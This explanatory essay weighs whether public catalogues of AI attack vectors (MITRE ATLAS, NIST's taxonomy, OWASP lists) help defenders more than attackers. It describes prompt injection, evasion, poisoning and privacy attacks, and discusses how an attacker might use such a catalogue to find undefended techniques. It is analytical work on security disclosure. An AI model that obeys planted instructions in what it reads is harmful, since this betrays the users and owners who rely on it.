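# Whether publishing lists of AI attack vectors helps defenders more than attackers

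## What is on a published list of AI attack vectors?

An attack catalogue is an organised, public list of attack vectors, which are ways to make an AI system fail, leak information or act against its owner's wishes. Government agencies, research organisations and volunteer groups publish these catalogues for free, mainly for the people who build and protect AI systems. Attackers can read them too, and people in the field disagree about which side gains more.

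MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a catalogue called ATLAS. One of its entries, "Adversarial AI Attacks", describes a technique in which attackers develop their own attack, perhaps from existing software libraries or ideas in public research papers. PromptRiskDB's *Adversarial AI Attacks*, a third-party page that displays the entry, lists no mitigations, meaning measures that make an attack less likely to succeed or less harmful. A developer can learn from the page that somebody may be preparing an attack on her model, but not what to do about it, and an attacker can see that the page lists nothing that would hinder him at this stage.

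The list may be empty because PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy, is missing some links. It also shows no attacker's goal for this technique, whereas the official data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), links the technique to a goal named Resource Development. The list might also be empty because attackers do this work on their own computers, where defenders cannot intervene, rather than because the problem is unsolved. MITRE notes the same difficulty with a neighbouring group of techniques, some of which attackers can carry out offline.

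### The main classes of attack

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. Four classes of attack make up much of the catalogues.

In an evasion attack, someone alters the input to a trained model so that the model gets it wrong. The stock example in MITRE's *Craft Adversarial Data* is an image that the model misclassifies although a person still recognises it. For instance, a model might label a photograph of a cat as a toaster because of changes too faint for a person to notice. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, mention real cases in which altered images led models to misclassify stop signs as speed-limit signs.

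A poisoning attack happens earlier, while the model is still learning. If someone adds a few hundred pictures of tulips labeled "rose" to a public collection of flower photographs, a plant-identification app that learns from the collection may misname tulips for as long as it runs. MITRE classifies the case of Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, as poisoning. Users sent Tay abusive messages, it began posting abuse itself, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours.

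Privacy attacks extract information about a model's training data or the model itself while leaving the model working. In a membership inference attack, for example, a cook might question a recipe-writing model until she can tell whether its training data included her grandmother's unpublished cake recipe.

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants text in material that a language model reads, and the model follows the text as an instruction. For example, if someone adds a line to a web page telling AI readers to answer in rhyme, an assistant asked for a plain summary of the page might produce a poem. A poem is harmless, but an AI agent that can send email or run programs might follow a planted instruction to do damage. The damage depends so heavily on the attacker's goal that Vassilev and colleagues index prompt injection under four headings: loss of availability, loss of integrity,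 loss of privacy, and misuse.

### Three catalogues

ATLAS describes attacks from the attacker's point of view. It grew out of an earlier matrix, which came from a partnership with 12 industry and academic research groups, according to Rubinlake's *MITRE ATLAS Valuta*. Its first entries were weaknesses and attacker behaviours that Microsoft and MITRE had vetted as effective against machine-learning systems in production. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of methods used by ordinary computer intruders. MITRE's fact sheet (2023) lists security analysts and AI developers as intended readers, and threat assessment and red teaming (authorised mock attacks on one's own system) among the uses. Entries are supposed to rest on attacks that have been observed in the world or that a red team has realistically demonstrated.

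Outside companies supply a good part of the material. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 of them, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Siemens. They also report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases.

The catalogue has four kinds of record. A tactic is an attacker's goal at some stage of an attack, such as getting initial access or stealing data. A technique is a way to achieve that goal, and many techniques are divided into sub-techniques. Mitigations are countermeasures. Case studies describe particular attacks, each labelled "incident" or "exercise".

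Secondary sources disagree about how many techniques, mitigations and case studies ATLAS contains. EC-Council, a body that trains and certifies security professionals, gives 170 techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies. AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an archived capture of the May 2026 release, lists 101 techniques. The official file for July 2026 accounts for most of the disagreement. It contains 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques, 178 in total, so EC-Council's 170 probably counts both from a somewhat earlier release. The file's mitigations are numbered up to 37, and MITRE added two of them in July, which fits EC-Council's earlier count of 35. The table compares these figures with those that MITRE (2021) gave when the ATLAS website opened and those in MITRE's *Updates* (2025).

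| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 (MITRE) | 16 | 30 | 17 | none in the count | 13 |
| September 2025 (MITRE) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| July 2026 (MITRE) | 16 | 101 | 77 | 37, if MITRE has dropped none | 57 in the slightly older count by EC-Council |

The list covered attacks before it covered defences. The 2021 release notes count no mitigations, and at the end of 2023 MITRE still described its set as a draft. The totals can mislead, since one mitigation can address dozens of techniques. Of the 13 lowest-numbered case studies, MITRE labels nine as exercises and four as incidents, and researchers rather than criminals were behind one of the four, so EC-Council's phrase "real-world case studies" needs correcting.

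The second catalogue is AI 100-2 E2025, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency. It is closer to a dictionary than to a field guide. It is meant to give people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems a common language on which later standards and practice guides can build. Its six authors include researchers from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and the British AI Security Institute. They chose the entries by reviewing the research literature, talking with experts and drawing on their own work, then took comments on a draft. The document has no legal force and does not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept.

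NIST's scheme separates predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces text or images. Within each, it groups attacks by whether they harm availability, integrity or privacy, enable misuse, or come through the supply chain from which a developer gets data and models. The index lists 23 numbered attack types, though three of the numbers are for model poisoning. Entries also differ by the stage at which the attack happens and by the attacker's abilities and knowledge. NIST describes mitigations and deliberately includes the limitations of widely used ones, and it has said that no foolproof defence exists. Developers need to know where a popular defence fails, but so do attackers trying to get past it.

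The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit run largely by volunteers, publishes much shorter lists. It became known for its "Top 10" of weaknesses in web applications. It added a Top 10 for applications built on language models in 2023, revised it for 2025, and published a separate Top 10 for AI agents in December 2025. Prompt injection is first on the 2025 language-model list, and hijacking of an agent's goal is first on the agent list. The lists are meant for developers and security teams who have limited time and need a starting point. Contributors propose risks, then debate and vote to choose ten, so the lists show which risks practitioners consider most serious, not how often they occur. A typical entry in the language-model list has a description, common examples, advice on prevention and a few example attack scenarios.

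These catalogues overlap, and their publishers borrow from one another. When MITRE added a mitigation in July 2026 that caps the computing resources an AI task may use, it cited OWASP's entry on "Unbounded Consumption". An attack that one publisher chose to omit would therefore quite likely still appear in another's list or in the research papers both draw on.

### One entry, field by field

ATLAS entry AML.T0001 covers attackers reading published research on the weaknesses of AI, which is the behaviour that critics of publication worry about. Its main fields in MITRE's July 2026 file are below.

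| Field | Content | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis | Shared vocabulary |
| Identifier | AML.T0001 | Lets people cite the same technique in test plans and incident reports |
| Description | Having picked a target, the attacker looks for existing work on that class of model, including working implementations of attacks | Explains the behaviour in general terms |
| References | None | Would point to papers or reports |
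| Dates | Created May 2021, modified May 2026 | Shows how fresh the entry is |
| Platform | Enterprise | Other entries have "Predictive AI", "Generative AI" or "Agentic AI" here |
| Maturity | Demonstrated | Grades the evidence that the technique works |
| Linked tactic | Reconnaissance | Places the technique within an attack |

MITRE introduced the maturity field in September 2025 with three grades. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research setting, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or against a realistic AI system, and "Realized" means a hostile actor has used it in a real incident. Cunningham and Dotter present the field as a filter that helps defenders tell emerging threats from mature ones and set priorities accordingly. MITRE grades attackers' use of published AI vulnerability research as "Demonstrated", not "Realized". This is weak evidence that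 attackers seldom read such research, because reading a paper leaves no trace on the victim's systems.

MITRE's file stores a technique's mitigations as separate links, not in the technique's own fields. Each link has a mitigation number, a technique number and a sentence of explanation. For example, "Deepfake Detection" is linked to phishing with the explanation that it can help identify and block phishing attempts that use generated content. A website displays all the links to a technique as its list of defences, so a technique with no links has a blank list.

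The links don't show how well a mitigation works or how many organisations have adopted it. MITRE grades the evidence for attacks but not for defences. Some mitigations are also indirect. "AI Red Team", which MITRE added in July 2026, is linked to 33 techniques and sub-techniques, and it recommends that an organisation attack its own system and repair what breaks. That is sensible advice, but a technique linked only to this mitigation would have an entry in its list of mitigations and no specific defence.

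### Levels of detail

People who argue about "publishing attacks" often have different kinds of publication in mind. The least detailed kind gives only the name of a class of attack, such as "evasion". A description adds, in general terms, how the attack works and what it achieves. A more specific publication names an affected product, so readers know where the attack succeeds. A proof of concept demonstrates, usually with code, that someone can exploit the weakness. The most detailed kind is a ready-made tool, which a person can run without understanding much of what it does.

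One ATLAS case study reaches nearly all of these levels. In 2019 researchers at Silent Break Security got past Proofpoint's email filter after building and studying a copy of it. MITRE's record classifies the attack as evasion, describes it briefly, names the product and links to the researchers' public code. MITRE has also released tools itself. In 2023 it published two plug-ins that add ATLAS techniques to Caldera, a program security teams use to imitate attackers, and Cunningham and Dotter announce a planned release of code for staging prompt-injection exercises against an organisation's chatbots. Arguments for or against publishing one level of detail, such as the word "evasion", do not automatically apply to another, such as the tools.

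The levels are not fully separate either, because a description can be enough for a reader with skill and resources to reconstruct what its publisher withheld. In 2019 OpenAI described its language model GPT-2 in a technical paper and released a smaller version, but held back the full model for fear of misuse. Researchers at Brown University rebuilt it from the published information and open-source components before OpenAI released the original. MITRE includes the episode in ATLAS and concludes that a skilled adversary with enough computing power could have done the same. The parallel with attack methods is loose, since a language model is not an exploit.

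### Classes, vulnerabilities and the quarrel over disclosure

A class of attack is a general method, such as prompt injection. A vulnerability is a specific flaw in a specific product, such as the one in Proofpoint's filter. The public CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) scheme assigns numbers to known vulnerabilities, and the Proofpoint flaw is CVE-2019-20634. An exploit is working code or a working procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability.

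The difference matters because a vulnerability is in a particular product, so someone who finds one can tell the product's maker privately and the public later. This practice is called coordinated disclosure. It may include an embargo, an agreed period in which everyone who knows of the flaw keeps it secret while the maker prepares a fix. Prompt injection affects many products, so there is no single maker to tell. A researcher could perhaps warn all the large AI developers at once, but no single patch would work for all of them, and a fix in one product would not protect the others.

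A CVE entry has a publication date and often the date of a fix, so researchers can count the attacks before and after each. A class of attack has no such dates, so much of the evidence about how attackers and defenders use published information concerns vulnerabilities. The dispute over AI catalogues also concerns classes of attack, and findings about vulnerabilities may not apply to them.

The dispute is older than computers. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs required that a military cipher stay safe even if the enemy captured a full description of it; only the key, which its users could change, had to stay secret. Computer security adopted this as Kerckhoffs's principle, along with a distrust of defences that rely on secrecy about how they work. In the 1990s, researchers on mailing lists such as Bugtraq went further and published flaws in full, often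 because vendors had ignored private warnings. In 2001, Scott Culp of Microsoft called the practice "information anarchy" and complained that it armed attackers. Coordinated disclosure became the usual compromise. Both sides have quoted Kerckhoffs's principle ever since, but he was writing for designers who could still change their systems, and he did not address whether to announce a weakness that nobody yet knows how to repair.

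## How can a list show an attacker which threats are undefended?

A coverage gap is a listed threat that has no adequate mitigation, or has one that few defenders use. Public material can contain signs of these gaps. A publisher may state that nobody has a good defence. A catalogue entry may list no mitigations. A survey of companies, or a comparison of security standards, may show that organisations neglect a threat. An attacker who can see what defenders spend money on may also guess which threats they have not addressed. All four inferences are weaker than they look when the attacker has one particular target in mind.

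### Statements that no good defence exists

A publisher's own statement is the most reliable of these signs, because experts wrote it deliberately. NIST, for example, states that no foolproof defence exists, so an attacker who reads this learns that no target is perfectly protected.

However, a defence can be useful without being foolproof. A filter that stops 95 attempts in 100 may be good enough if the company closes an account after three failed attempts. The damage also depends on what the company has connected to its model. If nobody can reliably stop prompt injection, an assistant that only summarises web pages might produce a silly summary, while one that can also send email might leak a customer's address. NIST's statement that no foolproof defence exists applies equally to both, so an attacker can't use it to tell them apart.

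### Empty lists of mitigations

Anyone can search MITRE's ATLAS for techniques with no linked mitigation. The search takes little effort because MITRE publishes the data in a machine-readable format. Cunningham and Dotter also describe a new "Knowledge Graph" that lets people explore and query the catalogue interactively.

A November 2024 copy of the catalogue, hosted by the Luxembourg incident-response centre CIRCL, gives an idea of what such a search turns up. The first 22 mitigations in MITRE's file have a total of 82 links to 42 different techniques and sub-techniques. Eighteen of the 42 have only one link, and none has more than five. A limit on how many queries a user may send to a model has ten links, the most of the 22 mitigations. All 82 links have the same likelihood label, "almost-certain", so a reader can't use it to tell strong defences from weak ones.

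The next table takes the first 25 techniques and sub-techniques in the companion file and checks them against those 22 mitigations.

| Links from the first 22 mitigations | Number of techniques and sub-techniques |
|---|---|
| At least one link | 10 |
| No link, but the broader technique it belongs to has one | 4 |
| No link at either level | 11 |

It would be a mistake to count the 15 blanks among the 25 entries as 15 gaps. Four of them belong to a broader technique that does have a link, and whoever compiled the links may have thought that enough. The other 11 all concern preparation, such as reading research, acquiring equipment or building a practice model, most of which happens out of defenders' reach and before the attacker has harmed anybody. Mitigations later in the file may also cover some of the 15. Because the file opens with preparatory techniques, the sample doesn't show what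 share of the whole catalogue is blank, and the current release has many more entries.

A blank can also mean that nobody has filled in the field yet. MITRE's notes for September 2025 list 15 new techniques and sub-techniques, nearly all of them about AI agents, and no new mitigations. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, the catalogue grew from 66 techniques in September to 84 by November. Cunningham and Dotter credit their project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques but only a little over 10 new mitigations. These numbers suggest that a recent entry often has a blank because it is new. They don't prove that defences are falling behind, because MITRE can link an old mitigation to a new technique. An attacker could compare an entry's creation date with its list of linked mitigations, but he would still be guessing why the list was empty.

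Conversely, MITRE does not grade how well mitigations work, so a technique linked to several of them may still have no good defence. An attacker looking only for techniques with no linked mitigations would miss it, and a defender might wrongly think she was safe if she relied on the links alone.

### What the maturity filter adds

A reader can use the Technique Maturity filter to combine MITRE's three grades of evidence with the number of mitigations linked to each technique. The November 2024 copy predates the grades, so the following table illustrates this combination with an invented catalogue of 50 techniques.

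| Maturity grade (invented data) | Techniques | Techniques with no linked mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 20 | 8 |
| Demonstrated | 20 | 4 |
| Realized | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 50 | 14 |

The catalogue offers no countermeasure for 14 techniques. Filtering for the "Realized" ones leaves two, which criminals have already used. A security team with little time would sensibly start with those two, and an attacker might do so for the same reasons.

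The filter probably helps an unskilled attacker more than a skilled one. "Realized" means somebody has already made the technique work against a victim, so a newcomer has less to prove for himself. A skilled attacker might prefer the eight "Feasible" techniques because defenders have had no incident to alarm them. But he would have to turn a research result into a working attack, which a grade and a blank field would not help him do.

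### Gaps in standards

Researchers also publish comparisons that show what security standards leave out. An attacker might infer that companies following a well-known standard don't defend against the threats it omits.

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) audits three documents that organisations use when they adopt AI: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework; a toolkit on AI and data protection from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data-protection regulator; and ALTAI, a European Union checklist for trustworthy AI. It reports 136 security concerns across the three. It estimates that NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed and that 80% of the high-risk concerns in the ICO toolkit remain unresolved.

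These percentages concern "security concerns", which *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* defines as recommendations or policies in a document that could compromise security if someone implemented them as written. They don't measure the share of known attacks that companies fail to defend against. Five researchers read each document line by line, recorded such passages separately, and kept a concern only if they could agree on it. Four industry experts then checked the results. The researchers scored each concern's probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4, and combined the two into a risk score. They also assigned it one of four root causes: a danger to sensitive data, a control that nobody could enforce, a process with missing instructions, or an ambiguous specification.

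The percentages therefore describe faults that the auditors found in the documents. The auditors did not check the documents against a catalogue of attacks or inspect any company's defences. A vague sentence can count as a concern even if every company that reads it does something sensible. Two decimal places suggest more precision than the method can support. If 69.23% is a plain count, it must be nine thirteenths of the concerns, for instance 27 out of 39, in which case reclassifying one concern would move the figure by more than two percentage points.

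The auditors agreed closely with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.88 for the NIST framework, 0.84 for the British toolkit and 0.90 for ALTAI. But this shows only that they applied their definition consistently. They also acknowledge that the British and European documents were not written as security standards, but object that organisations rely on them for security anyway.

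Other comparisons are less numerical. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues that NIST's risk framework lacks the detailed list of threats that practitioners need, that NIST's taxonomy of attacks is less useful for day-to-day operations, and that even together they are incomplete. Cisco was presenting its own framework, so it had a reason to look for shortcomings in others. Calling the coverage incomplete is also too general to help an attacker much. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* is more specific. It identifies an area of physical security in which current standards rarely recommend enough protection outside classified sites. It also recommends interim measures, so an operator can start on repairs the same day. An attacker learns where operators might be weak, but not which of them already exceed the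 standard.

Standards don't reliably show what a company defends against, because the company may follow several, do more than any of them requires, or ignore them all. A survey of companies about their defenses would be better evidence of neglect, although it would usually report percentages for an industry without naming the firms.

### What visible defences give away

Defenders can also reveal their weak points by what they do. If a bank announces a large programme against prompt injection, an attacker might conclude that the bank has less money left to protect its training data.

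Economists have studied this reasoning for physical targets. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) models a defender who divides resources among several locations and an attacker who then picks one to attack. The attacker sees how the resources are divided, but the defender doesn't know what the attacker values. An earlier draft of the paper describes how more protection at one location makes an attack on the others more likely.

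In the model, the defender sometimes does best to leave a location undefended, and sometimes prefers a location to stay more vulnerable even when she could make it safer for free. A weak spot may draw the attacker away from something the defender values more. A gap the attacker can see could therefore be one where the defender can tolerate an attack.

*Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) models a defender who knows how vulnerable a site is and an attacker who doesn't. If the defender spends more on a weak site, she expects to lose less when somebody attacks it. But the attacker may infer from the spending that the site is weak, which makes an attack more likely.

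Suppose a museum director knows that the coin room's window is rotten. If she posts extra guards in a room only when its window is rotten, a burglar can find the bad window by counting guards. She could avoid this by posting the same number of guards in the coin room whether its window is rotten or sound, so that counting them would reveal nothing about the window.

Powell finds that the defender should generally do this when additional spending achieves no more at a more vulnerable site than at a less vulnerable one. Secrecy then matters more than extra protection for the weak site. The advice may change if spending achieves more at the more vulnerable site. If one more guard makes a rotten window almost as safe as a sound one, the director may do better to post the guard there, even though the burglar will notice.

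Together, the two models make it hard for an attacker to interpret a defender's choices. Suppose a software company advertises ten jobs in defence against prompt injection. An attacker might infer that the company is neglecting poisoning, as in Bier and colleagues' model, or that it has a serious problem with prompt injection, as in Powell's. The company may also just be growing. Both papers are theoretical, and both assume that the attacker can observe the defender's choices. An attacker can count the guards at a museum but usually can't see how much a software company spends on cleaning its training data.

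### When the attacker knows only that a model has a defence

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) address a related question by measuring how much an attacker gains from knowing whether a model has a defence but not which one.

The study covers evasion attacks on image classifiers. The attacker has no access to the target model, so he alters an image to fool a stand-in model of his own and hopes it will fool the target too. The defender decides whether to use a model with a defence against altered images, and the attacker decides whether his stand-in should have one.

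Fenaux and colleagues ran nine published attack methods on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They used 181 image classifiers, 18 as stand-ins and the rest as targets, after dropping nine that were incompatible with at least one method. The table shows how often the targets mislabelled images, averaged over the nine methods. The defended stand-in shown is the one of middling strength among those they tried.

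| Image collection | Target | Errors without an attack | Errors with an undefended stand-in | Errors with a defended stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 5.98% | 77.41% | 26.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 12.28% | 14.82% | 21.28% |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 24.22% | 57.43% | 32.38% |
| ImageNet | Defended | 28.34% | 30.04% | 32.56% |

An attacker does better on average when his stand-in matches the target. Against an undefended target on CIFAR-10, a matching stand-in lets him cause errors on about three quarters of the images, compared with about a quarter for a mismatched one. The difference is much smaller against defended targets.

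A company may lose less security than this by announcing its defence, because a sensible attacker who knows nothing about the target will guess that it has one and will often be right. Fenaux and colleagues therefore compared two games. In the first, attacker and defender choose at the same time, and either may choose at random with any odds they like. In the second, the defender commits to one kind of model, and the attacker sees which kind before choosing his stand-in. The extra errors in the second game show how much security the defender loses through transparency.

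One of the attack methods, VNI-FGSM, gives these error rates on ImageNet.

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended stand-in | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended stand-in | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender must show her choice, she picks the defended model, the attacker matches it with a defended stand-in, and the error rate is 36.41%. If she can keep her choice secret, she does slightly better by using an undefended model 21.53% of the time. The attacker then causes an error rate of 36.07% with either kind of stand-in, so he can't gain by switching. Transparency therefore raises the defender's error rate by 0.34 percentage points.

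Across the nine attack methods and two image collections, transparency helped the attacker in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points, and made no difference in the other seven. When Fenaux and colleagues let the attacker choose among the nine methods, as a real attacker would, the gain was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

They conclude that transparency can be at odds with security, and that even a minor disclosure can do harm. The numbers support this, but they are small and depend on a defender who would otherwise choose at random whether to deploy an undefended model, which few companies are likely to do. In the ImageNet example, the defender could publish her odds of deploying each kind of model without losing anything, because those odds leave the attacker indifferent between his two stand-ins. She loses only if he learns which kind he is facing.

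The design also excludes any benefit from transparency. The defender has fewer options in the second game than in the first, so she can never do better in it, and the model leaves out customers who demand better protection and outside researchers who find a flaw in the defence. But an attacker who doesn't reason strategically could gain far more than a point. In VNI-FGSM attacks on defended CIFAR-10 models, switching from an undefended to a defended stand-in raises the error rate from 15.68% to 29.47%. Earlier benchmarks had used only undefended stand-ins, and Fenaux and colleagues estimate that this understated the effect of such attacks on defended models by a factor of up to 3.73. Their correction helps defenders who trusted those benchmarks, but attackers can also learn from it which stand-in to use.

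An attacker learns less from an attack catalogue than from the defender in this experiment, who tells him about her own model. A catalogue entry describes a class of attack, so he still has to find out what any particular target has done about it.

### From a gap in the list to a gap at the target

In the invented catalogue of 50 techniques, 14 have no linked mitigation. Suppose that eight of these have no adequate defence, while the other six are blank because nobody has filled in the field or because the links are recorded elsewhere. Suppose also that each technique works only on a kind of system that one company in four uses. If an attacker picks one of the 14 techniques and one company at random, the chance that the company is exposed to that technique is 8/14 × 1/4, or one in seven.

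Inferring from a general gap that a company is exposed is more useful to opportunists than to attackers with a specific target, provided that the opportunists can carry out the technique at all. The inference is wrong six times out of seven, so someone determined to break into one company will do better by studying that company. It may still be quite a good guide for someone who will take any victim. If he can easily try the same technique on a hundred companies, he doesn't need to know in advance which 25 are exposed.

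How much a list helps an attacker also depends on how slow or risky each attempt is. An attacker who can test 50 techniques against a chatbot in an evening, unnoticed, gains little from knowing which 14 to test first. But if each attempt takes weeks of preparation or risks alerting the target, cutting 50 candidates to 14 avoids much of that work or risk, even if several of the 14 turn out to be useless.

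The first mitigation in MITRE's November 2024 file recommends that organisations limit what they publish about the machine learning in their products, because attackers can use such details to choose targets and tailor attacks. MITRE links this mitigation to four techniques, including searching the target's research papers and websites.

None of the 22 mitigations in the sample, including this one, is linked to AML.T0001, the entry on searching for published research about AI vulnerabilities. According to the entry's description in MITRE's file, there is often ample research on the weaknesses of common models. A company can't withdraw other people's papers, but it can make it harder for an attacker to find out whether those papers apply to its systems.

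### Attention without new information

A list may also help an attacker who infers nothing from it about defences. In *Information Hazards* (2011), which classifies the ways true information can do harm, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls one of them an attention hazard. Drawing attention to an idea can increase risk even if the idea is already public, because a potential attacker may not have thought to look for it or realised that it was worth his time.

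Writers on biosecurity often illustrate this with a memo that Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a senior figure close to al-Qaeda's leadership, wrote in April 1999. Alan Cullison, a reporter for the *Wall Street Journal*, found it on a computer he bought in Kabul after the Taliban fled, and published a translation in *The Atlantic* in 2004. Zawahiri wrote that the group became aware of biological and chemical weapons only when its enemies repeatedly expressed concern that people could make them from easily available materials. He also thought it important that such weapons are very difficult to defend against.

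The memo is unusually direct evidence, since attackers rarely write down where they got an idea. It also connects al-Qaeda's attention to a gap in defences, because Zawahiri noted that defence was difficult. But it is a single document, and the warnings he described were public expressions of alarm, not entries in a technical catalogue. Although the group was aware of biological weapons and later set up a laboratory in Afghanistan, no evidence has emerged that it produced a usable one.

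Attention hazards in AI probably depend on how well known a threat already is. Prompt injection tops OWASP's list and is constantly discussed, so one more mention will alert hardly anyone. Mentioning an obscure technique is more likely to alert attackers, especially if the publisher singles it out as both proven and undefended. A Top 10 list also focuses the attention of both defenders and attackers more than a catalogue of 178 techniques and sub-techniques does.

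## When would publication reduce harm rather than increase it?

Publishing a list of attack vectors reduces harm if the repairs developers make in response prevent more damage than the extra or better-aimed attacks cause. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine whether this happens for AI research.

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after the debate over GPT-2, in which both sides had borrowed their arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. A team at the University of Washington released the code for Grover, a model it had built to write fake news, arguing that malicious people could easily build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it. Such arguments often hold for software flaws, and Shevlane and Dafoe asked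 whether they also hold for AI.

### What attackers gain

An attacker gains nothing from a publication if he would have discovered its content himself or heard it from other attackers anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe call such knowledge counterfactual possession. They warn against judging this by the most capable attackers. A government that spreads disinformation may employ researchers who could rediscover a technique, but many other wrongdoers have no such staff.

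Attackers also gain nothing from research they can't use. Shevlane and Dafoe call the ability to use it "absorption and application capacity." This depends on whether attackers read and understand the research, how much equipment and further knowledge they need to act on it, and how easily defensive knowledge can be used for an attack. For instance, the design of a fraud detector may show a fraudster how to avoid detection.

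Publication therefore most helps attackers who have enough skill to apply the knowledge but not enough to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". Imagine 100 would-be attackers, of whom 20 would discover a technique by themselves and 50 couldn't use a description of it. Publishing the description helps the remaining 30. If the publisher adds a tool that anybody can run, publication helps all 80 who wouldn't have discovered the technique themselves.

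Publishing a discovery that only a handful of the world's best scientists could make helps a wider range of attackers, because even very skilled ones learn something new. Who benefits also depends on what is published. An original insight is most useful to skilled attackers who had almost reached it themselves, while code is most useful to less skilled attackers, since experts could write it from the paper. A trained model helps people who can't afford to train one.

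### What defenders gain

Defenders also benefit only from knowledge they would otherwise lack and can use. If a technology has only one obvious misuse, a warning about it is redundant, but a warning about one of many hidden weaknesses can be valuable. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that defenders are sometimes large technology companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and are likely to discover the relevant insight themselves. A two-person company that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model probably has more to learn from a list.

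Three further factors apply to defenders.

- **Resources for finding solutions.** Publication is more useful if it leads more people to work on a defence.
- **Availability of a solution.** A superficial flaw is easier to remove than one that comes from a system's basic design. If nobody can remove the flaw, it may still help to detect attacks, provided that detection stops or deters them.
- **Cost of spreading the solution.** The owner of a website can change its code once for all visitors, whereas replacing a faulty type of door lock requires action from every building owner.

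Programmers can often write a patch for a software flaw within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers are also fairly likely to find software flaws by themselves, since finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think that disclosing software flaws is often good for security, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch.

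Publication helps defenders less in other fields. Research on how to make a dangerous virus gives them little if nobody can develop a vaccine. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour defend against one. If an attack could do great harm, publishing it could be more dangerous, but any defence that publication might bring is also worth more.

### A rule for the whole field

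Researchers often defend publishing a risky paper by saying that someone else would soon publish the same thing, or that the paper adds little to what is already in print. Shevlane and Dafoe want them to set both arguments aside and ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

Suppose ten laboratories have all found the same attack. Each can truthfully say that its own paper would make almost no difference, because the other nine will publish. If all ten reason this way, attackers get the attack, even though all ten might have preferred that nobody publish it. Under the rule, each laboratory instead compares what would happen if all ten published with what would happen if none did.

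This is a good way to choose a norm, but it doesn't predict what one publisher can achieve. If nine laboratories have already published an attack, the tenth can't make it secret again by keeping quiet, and its silence may deprive developers of the clearest explanation. The problem is especially serious for attack catalogues, which draw heavily on published papers and on each other. MITRE could reasonably apply the rule to an unpublished technique sent in by a member company, but it seems to have less reason to ignore the existing literature when it summarises a famous paper.

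### Is AI less favourable to openness than software?

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that people often misuse AI to exploit social habits, which nobody can patch. In 2019, for example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the habit of recognising people by voice, which is too useful to give up easily.

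They also doubt that detection will make up for this. Attackers can train their systems to evade a detector. When the Grover team discarded the fake articles that its detector caught, the detector was worse at recognising the remaining ones unless the team trained it on many of them. A detector that works in the laboratory may also be impractical to use outside it. Catching faked voices might require monitoring telephone calls, paying for a lot of computing and accepting false alarms about real people.

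Shevlane and Dafoe describe their analysis as preliminary. They don't measure any of the factors, and they leave out benefits of publication other than security, such as scientific progress and outside scrutiny of laboratories. Those benefits could make publication worthwhile overall even where it makes misuse somewhat worse.

Their conclusion also doesn't automatically apply to attack catalogues. They discuss research that lets people use AI to attack others, while ATLAS and the lists from NIST and OWASP mainly concern attacks on AI systems. The two subjects overlap, since ATLAS covers phishing with generated content and NIST has a category for misuse. The argument about social habits applies unchanged to those entries.

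Defending against voice cloning requires people to stop trusting voices, but most other attacks on these lists can be countered without changing the public's habits. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can update the software for every user at once, as it would to fix an ordinary software flaw. However, an attack on an AI system may have no good fix to distribute. Fixes for prompt injection, for example, would be easy to distribute, but few good ones exist.

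The argument about detection also applies well to AI, especially to evasion attacks. So do the Goldilocks zone and the whole-field rule, because they concern how knowledge spreads, regardless of the target. It is still unclear how far each listed attack shares the features that make openness work for software.

### When secrecy would fail anyway

Peter Swire, an American law professor, had earlier tried to explain why computer experts and soldiers give opposite advice about secrecy. Computer experts say there is no security through obscurity, while a Second World War slogan was "loose lips sink ships". In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, Swire (2004) announced an article on when each slogan is true, and said both are often wrong.

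Swire's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* sorts cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary of the article.

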